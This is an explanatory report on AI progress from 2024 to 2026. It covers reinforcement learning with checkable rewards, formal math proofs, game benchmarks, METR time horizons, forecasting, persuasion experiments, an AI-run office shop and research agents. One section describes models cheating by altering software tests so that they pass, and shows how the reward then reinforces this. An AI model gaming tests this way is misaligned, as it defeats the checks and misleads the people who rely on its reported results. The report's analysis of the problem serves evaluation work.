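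The comparison is strict, because two correct descriptions of the same game can differ in how much detail they give. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning and did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans. Still, nearly every program ran, so a successful run is almost no evidence that the program describes the right game.

The difficulty grew when Djaffal and colleagues turned to everyday situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, where no official rules exist and several descriptions may be reasonable. Only 104 of 135 formal models passed the mechanical checks, and four of the five language models mostly left out elements the researchers had expected. In other scenarios, adding a country's name to an otherwise identical description changed which outcomes were possible in the resulting model. Winograd could complete the list of facts for SHRDLU's table because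 he had created the table. A language model can now write such a list in seconds, but someone still has to decide which facts belong on it when the subject is a dispute over seating at a dinner.

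## Training on tasks with a checkable score, 2024 to 2026

A model that only predicts text learns from what people have written. In 2024 developers began adding large amounts of training in which the model attempts a problem and learns from a checkable reward. A program computes this reward by testing whether the model succeeded, for example by running code or checking a proof. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the first widely used language model to depend heavily on this method.

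Sutskever argued that a model has to learn about the world to predict text. Developers who use checkable rewards do not need that to be true of every subject, because they can turn a task into a game and have the model practise it.

### Turning work into a game

Software repair is the easiest example. Developers find a bug that somebody has already fixed, restore the program to its state before the fix, and keep the tests that the fixed version passes. The model receives a copy on an isolated computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. When it stops, a script runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The developers can then delete the copy and repeat the task thousands of times. This gives the task nearly all the features that chess has and war lacks, including a fixed starting position, an exact score and unlimited retries.

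Most of the difficulty lies in building the check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. Preparation can often widen the difference. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and enough test cases make it possible to check code without reading it. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, report that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

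The conversion also removes part of the job. Before the model gets the bug, someone has already noticed it, decided it was worth fixing and chosen what the program should do instead.

### One training step

Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used version of the training step in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because chance affects the choice of each token.
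2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 or 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average and calculates an advantage, A.
4. A training program adjusts the network to make every token more probable in attempts with a positive advantage, and less probable in attempts with a negative one.

The advantage is:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two successes together count as much as the six failures, so a rare success changes the network more than a common one.

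If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it may have written thousands of tokens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
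|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Training on text still comes first because a network that started from random numbers would practically never write a correct proof, leaving no successes to reinforce. AlphaZero could start that way because even two very weak chess players eventually finish a game, and one of them sometimes wins. A language model first learns to predict text, which lets it succeed occasionally, and practice then makes those successes more frequent.

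The step is also crude because it gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result. It therefore rewards bad reasoning as much as good reasoning when both reach the right answer.

In his essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao sums up the change as "RL finally generalizes", where RL is reinforcement learning. He means that one training recipe now works for software engineering, difficult mathematics, operating a computer with a mouse and even creative writing. This is strong evidence that the method transfers between tasks. It does not show whether practice at mathematics makes a model better at anything else. That is hard to test from outside, because developers train the same network on all these tasks at once.

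### From answer keys to open problems

Mathematics suits this training better than almost any other subject. FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of hard problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model then solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

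The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Some early "failures" may therefore have been correct answers that the program marked wrong, so even in mathematics an exact score can stay wrong for a long time. However, such marking errors could not account for a rise of more than 90 points.

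An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has solved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it did more work on open problems because its models had saturated its existing tests. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles.

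The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, which relied on the first. OpenAI also revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar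 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI published only what it considered significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't show that the model solves 9% of open problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

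The most secure result came from a different company. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

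1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people repeated this.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed this.

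Computers can do the last three, but the first requires people who understand the subject, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is the theorem people wanted. This mattered in another announcement, on 26 October, when OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI presented this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The physicist Peter Woit, a harsh critic, made a precise objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He wrote that the official description of the problem specifically excludes this kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties, and that OpenAI had not done so.

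Other claims are less settled than the Riemann proof. OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and spent another 17 hours formalizing and verifying their solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem about the limits of efficient computation. Anthropic's proof has passed three independent checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

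The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a model full of compressed human knowledge can make discoveries, which Patel's sceptic had doubted. Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

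The result is much weaker evidence of what AI can do outside mathematics. A formal statement about prime numbers contains everything that determines whether it is true, so mastering the representation comes very close to mastering what it represents. A written plan for a wedding omits much of what determines how the wedding goes, including how the guests behave. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

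### Games that come without rules

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of general reasoning for AI, released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small computer games with no instructions, so a player has to learn by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

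On the same day Astra also scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which does not favour any company's model. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Context probably matters so much here because a player learns the rules from earlier moves. If the record of those moves grows too long and the software drops the wrong part, the model has to discover the rules again.

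The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, which is reasonable because the others did not have software made for them. The 99.9% figure is equally valid as a measure of what the complete system can do. Neither figure shows why Astra improved on earlier models. The test games were not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, but developers can train a model on similar games.

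Other researchers have found that language models are very bad at games. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius describes what happened when his group adapted an older set of video games to test them: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." Without a date and a list of models, this result can't be compared with Astra's score. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 games adapted from popular ones on Apple's App Store and Steam, and compares the models with 106 people.

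Each person played a game for two minutes. For the models, the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its actions for the next second, so models could take as long as they needed to think. They could also keep notes. The best model still scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not significant. Models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved.

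On most games the models made some progress, typically reaching 10 to 30% of the human level, but on 30 to 40% of games they made almost none. Ying and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. A model that scored 20 on two thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would get about 7 by this method, but nearly 14 by an ordinary average.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the code for these games, with people testing them and asking for changes. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then scored less than 10% of the human level at playing them. So a model can produce an exact description of a small world and still act badly in it. Games have scores too, so the lack of a checkable reward cannot explain the failure. More likely, developers had given these models a lot of practice at writing code and little at playing games of this kind. If so, skill at writing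 code did not transfer to playing the games, though later scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the weakness was not permanent.

### How much of the world can a program check?

Wei draws a general conclusion from the success of this training, which he calls verifier's law. The easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and all tasks that are solvable and easy to verify "will be solved by AI". A task suits this training best if it meets five conditions:

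- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a check takes only seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His main evidence is that it has already solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. The results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 also support his prediction. But this evidence is of little use for judging AI's ability at tasks that are hard to check because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions is unlikely to become popular. With few scores for such tasks, AI could be doing badly at them, or better than anyone realises. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at tasks that are easy to verify.

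Wei's own counterexample is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years. Alperen Keles, whose writing on the subject Wei recommends, raises a different objection that applies even to software. A computer checks only what somebody chose to test, and two people would probably write different tests for the same system. A checkable reward therefore reflects a human judgement about what matters, and training does not improve that judgement.

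David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend training to tasks like the diet. They concede that systems such as AlphaZero never moved from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose letting AI systems act over months or years and learn from what happens. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice can only judge whether it looks good, and will mark down a better idea that experts don't yet appreciate. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on measurements such as the user's resting heart rate, sleep and step count. A separate network would combine the measurements to suit each user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the network.

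In support, they argue that an AI trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that training it on more text from the same period would not have corrected it. People improved on such explanations by making predictions and running experiments. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected more bluntly that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.

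This is a fair description of a model trained only on text. It fits less well once a model has written thousands of programs, run them and learned from which ones worked, because a failed test is an actual event. However, this training takes place inside a computer that developers can reset.

The training step is much harder to run outside the computer. Eight attempts at fixing a bug may take a few minutes, but trying eight ways to make somebody fitter would require eight similar people and several months, and an illness or a new job might affect the outcome more than the advice did. Heart rate is also an imperfect measure of health, since a drug can lower it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton are probably right that the world offers plenty of signals, but many are too slow or too noisy to meet Wei's conditions.

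In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, Ankit Maloo argues that the difficulty is predicting how other people will react. His example is a new employee who asks ChatGPT for a message to Priya, an overworked designer whose feedback he needs. The draft is polite and tells her there is no rush. A friend thinks it is perfect, but a colleague who knows Priya warns that she will read "no rush" as permission to ignore it. Maloo argues that developers train models to please people like the friend, who judged the text without predicting how Priya would respond.

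He divides work into chess-like and poker-like parts. Code, formal proofs and invoice matching are chess-like, because the rules are fixed and nobody is trying to defeat the model. Negotiation and litigation are poker-like, because other people have private information and adapt to what the model does. Many jobs contain both, and he thinks outsiders notice the chess-like parts and overlook the rest. The division does not depend on difficulty. Proving a theorem is much harder than negotiating a salary, but it is more like chess. This fits well with the events of 2026, when a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while people still disputed how useful models were in ordinary offices.

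But poker is a bad example of something AI can't do. Maloo's own example of good play is Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players by balancing its strategy so that nobody could learn anything from its bets. Poker has fixed rules, and a program can practice on unlimited hands. But the office has no simulator of Priya. Developers could try to make one out of another language model, but the first model would then learn how to persuade a language model, and that might not work on her. Maloo also claims, without experimental evidence, that models cannot detect when an opponent is probing them for weaknesses.

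Yao worked on AI agents at OpenAI and is much more optimistic about the method, but he starts from a similar puzzle. AI has beaten champions at board games and passed demanding exams, while the economy has changed little. He calls this the utility problem and blames the way researchers set up their tests. In most tests, the system receives a task and works alone until it finishes, whereas an employee keeps asking questions and receiving corrections. Researchers also treat tasks as separate. A system might attempt 500 of them in any order and receive the average score, so forgetting everything after each task doesn't lower its score, although an employee needs to remember earlier work.

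Yao's explanation is plausible, and it implies that better tests would lead to more useful systems. Lambert gives it some support in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, with an example from early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models in the same week. The models' benchmark scores were almost equal and did not help anyone choose between them, but people who used the models for long tasks found real differences. The economy could also be slow to change for reasons unrelated to testing, such as the years firms take to reorganise work around a new tool. Benchmarks cannot distinguish between these explanations, though field trials can help.

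### When cheating raises the score

Checkable rewards also reinforce any cheating that the checker misses. Suppose the two successful attempts at fixing the bug passed because the model altered the tests. Each would still receive an advantage of +1.73, and the six honest failures would each receive −0.58, so the update would make the model more likely to alter tests.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task AI can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

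chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long.

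METR estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Nearly all the tasks involve software or similar work that METR can score, so a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can do any office task that takes a person two working days.

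To see what cheating does to the estimate, imagine 20 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. The model succeeds honestly in eight, fails in eight and cheats in four. With β set to 1, the formula gives three quite different time horizons:

| How the tester treats cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20, or 40% | 5.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 8 of 16, or 50% | 8 hours |
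| As success | 12 of 20, or 60% | 12 hours |

METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for the model, each based on a different way of counting cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. The best way to count cheating depends on what the number is for. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, since the company would have to redo the work. Someone estimating what the model could do without cheating might exclude the attempts in which it cheated, but that assumes it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the others, and a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it cannot do.

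## Language models judged by results outside the test, 2025 and 2026

Some models can pass a software test by altering it, but they have no similar way to change the result of an election. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 judged models by real events or by the decisions of customers or experts, with very uneven results. The best systems built on language models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, and they persuade strangers better than professionals do. Agents have done much worse at freelance projects and open research questions. A huge rise in coding activity has led to a much smaller rise in finished software.

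### Forecasting real events

A forecasting question asks for the probability of something nobody knows yet, such as whether one country will attack another by a certain date. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that are still open when a model answers, so the answers can't be in its training data. A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, a forecaster can expect this score on average:

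expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill cannot remove the second term. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who forecasts 60% expects 0.22. Over 50 such questions, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about one time in five. Establishing a small difference between good forecasters therefore takes many questions.

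AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the models on ForecastBench trailed them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and combines the forecasts of several models.

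"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". The institute tested how surprising the results would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Those values are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering new questions.

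*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes the comparison. It points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although trials have shown that teams beat individuals. It also suggests that the models may have copied market prices. About half of ForecastBench consists of "market questions", taken from sites where people bet on or predict events, and the models are given the current market price. An earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

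The copying objection is good, but it also applies to people. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse on market questions than the market price available to them. None reliably beat that price after he corrected for the number of forecasters tested. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. So matching superforecasters on these questions shows that a system can use a market about as well as they can. It is much weaker evidence about questions without a market.

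Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more recent comparison in which AI systems ("bots") and paid professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals, where zero would mean a tie.

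| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". That was true until the middle of 2025, but by 2026 the margin had almost disappeared. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best specialised systems nearly tied with the professionals, and the result does not extend to any chatbot that someone asks for a probability.

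The result that attracted the most attention came from the Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of this at 15% that summer. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Few of the ten best people and ten best bots from the spring were still near the top halfway through the summer. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence of skill than one winner, but the larger Metaculus tournaments provide better evidence than either.

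Some developers have bet real money on their systems' forecasts. One of the founders of the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, reported a more ordinary gain of 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. The Preseen founder's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such results because they are exceptional. It may also owe as much to diligence as to judgement, since a bot can check hundreds of small markets every week for prices that look wrong. Astral Codex Ten notes that the founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already made most of the easy profits. Companies now pay for forecasts too. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the British start-up Mantic forecasts regulatory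 changes for a large American company.

Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement for the newer systems in August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the matter, but the Metaculus scores changed in the same direction.

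Forecasting is like a game in that each question eventually has an agreed answer and the score is exact. Developers can also give a bot only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again, which no human forecaster can do. But they can't replay the event itself with one thing changed. That limits what anyone can learn about conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

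The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. The method is sensible, but it is unclear whether a bot that does well at this could also predict how a real police budget affects crime. People once asked the same question about whether skill at chess would carry over to the world.

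### Persuading people to give money away

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. People's responses determined which persuaders succeeded. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The six AI persuaders ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

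The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, could prepare for weeks, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
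|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

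Limiting the AI had a much larger effect. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at a debater's pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI apparently won by supplying a lot of information quickly, and may not have needed a subtle understanding of the person it was talking to.

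The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers were used to talking to people, so the medium was unfamiliar to them, and each participant had only £1 at stake.

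In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the participants were paid strangers who had agreed to chat, so the result may not carry over to persuaders whom people already know, such as a colleague messaging Maloo's overworked designer.

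### A difficulty for the simple sceptical view

Language models have used their skill with text to give accurate probabilities for future events and to persuade people to donate real money, without a separate system for politics or fundraising. Those events were not in the training text, and people can change their minds for reasons that no rulebook lists. These results are hard to fit into the simplest sceptical view, that a language model will be no better at the things words describe than Deep Blue was at war.

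The results also bear on a more careful prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near. They predicted that AI would not outperform trained people by much at forecasting and persuasion. Astral Codex Ten quotes them as arguing that some error in these tasks is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. In the Brier formula, their claim means that q(1 − q) accounts for most of a good forecaster's score and (p − q)² is already small.

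Their prediction about forecasting has held so far, since the best bots have matched the professionals but not clearly passed them. If the bots stop improving at about this point, that will support the idea of a limit. Their prediction about persuasion concerned getting people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't refute it, because giving a few pence to children in need is hardly acting against one's own interests. But a five-point lead over elite debaters does show that people were not close to the limit of persuasion in typed conversation.

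A sceptic can argue more narrowly that both tasks end in text, either a number with reasons or a message, and reward wide reading and speed. Neither requires the model to carry out a long plan, keep track of a customer or repair its own mistakes. This distinction is reasonable, and the weaker results mostly come from work that does require these things. But a sceptic who relies on it gives up the general claim that mastery of text stays within text, and must explain which outside tasks will remain hard for models and why.

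### Freelance projects and an office shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do paid freelance work. It used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human judges then compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced work judged acceptable on 2.5% of the projects.

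That is a very low figure for systems that did well on written tests. But the agents were from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The agents also could not ask the client questions or revise a draft after feedback, which are both part of freelance work. A person might fail some of these projects too under the same limits.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with real customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

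A second phase used newer models and better tools, including customer-record software. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London, and reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared over the phase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the business had become profitable, but legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. In one case, an employee suggested a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, and the AI was ready to agree until someone mentioned that American law bans trading in onion futures.

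The onion contract shows what an open-ended domain is like. No list of rules for the shop would have included that law, and the model had probably read about it without thinking to apply it. The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, so an ordinary shop might have lost less money in the first phase. Project Vend deliberately put a model in charge of real goods, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that agents under test that year also acted on real outside systems, so a model can sometimes affect things outside its test.

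### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

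The main measure was whether someone completed three connected tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The difference is well within chance, but nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of three quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times.

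The models did somewhat better on other measures. Of the people who had them, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with the models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

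How much the models helped depended on the task. Growing cells requires patience and a clear procedure, and the models could give step-by-step instructions. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. People with access to the models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how a skilled person's hands move.

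Over the eight weeks, people without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that they had helped. This may be because fluent advice seems more useful to people who haven't had to follow it. The models ran without their safety filters, so automatic blocking can't explain the small effect. The trial tested beginners using 2025 models, so it doesn't show how much a newer model would help, or how well an experienced biologist or a robot would do with the same advice.

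### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts judge work that has no answer key. They gave AI agents the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

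Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running experiments, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model may lack an ability rather than an opportunity. The agents had time, money and working code, and nobody obstructed them. But the sample was only two papers from one field. The graders had also already answered the question themselves, so they might have undervalued a different but reasonable approach. The agents did not have the conversations and abandoned attempts that had led the authors to their own answer.

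The result contrasts with the mathematical proofs of the same year. Someone trying to prove a conjecture already knows what would count as success, but in much of machine learning, researchers must also decide which experiment would be informative and notice when a result isn't worth pursuing.

### More code than software

In software, researchers can compare how much code people write with how much of it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on the use of AI tools by more than 100,000 developers with their records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares what developers did after adopting a tool with what similar developers did over the same period.

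Autocomplete tools, which finish lines as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (published versions) by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

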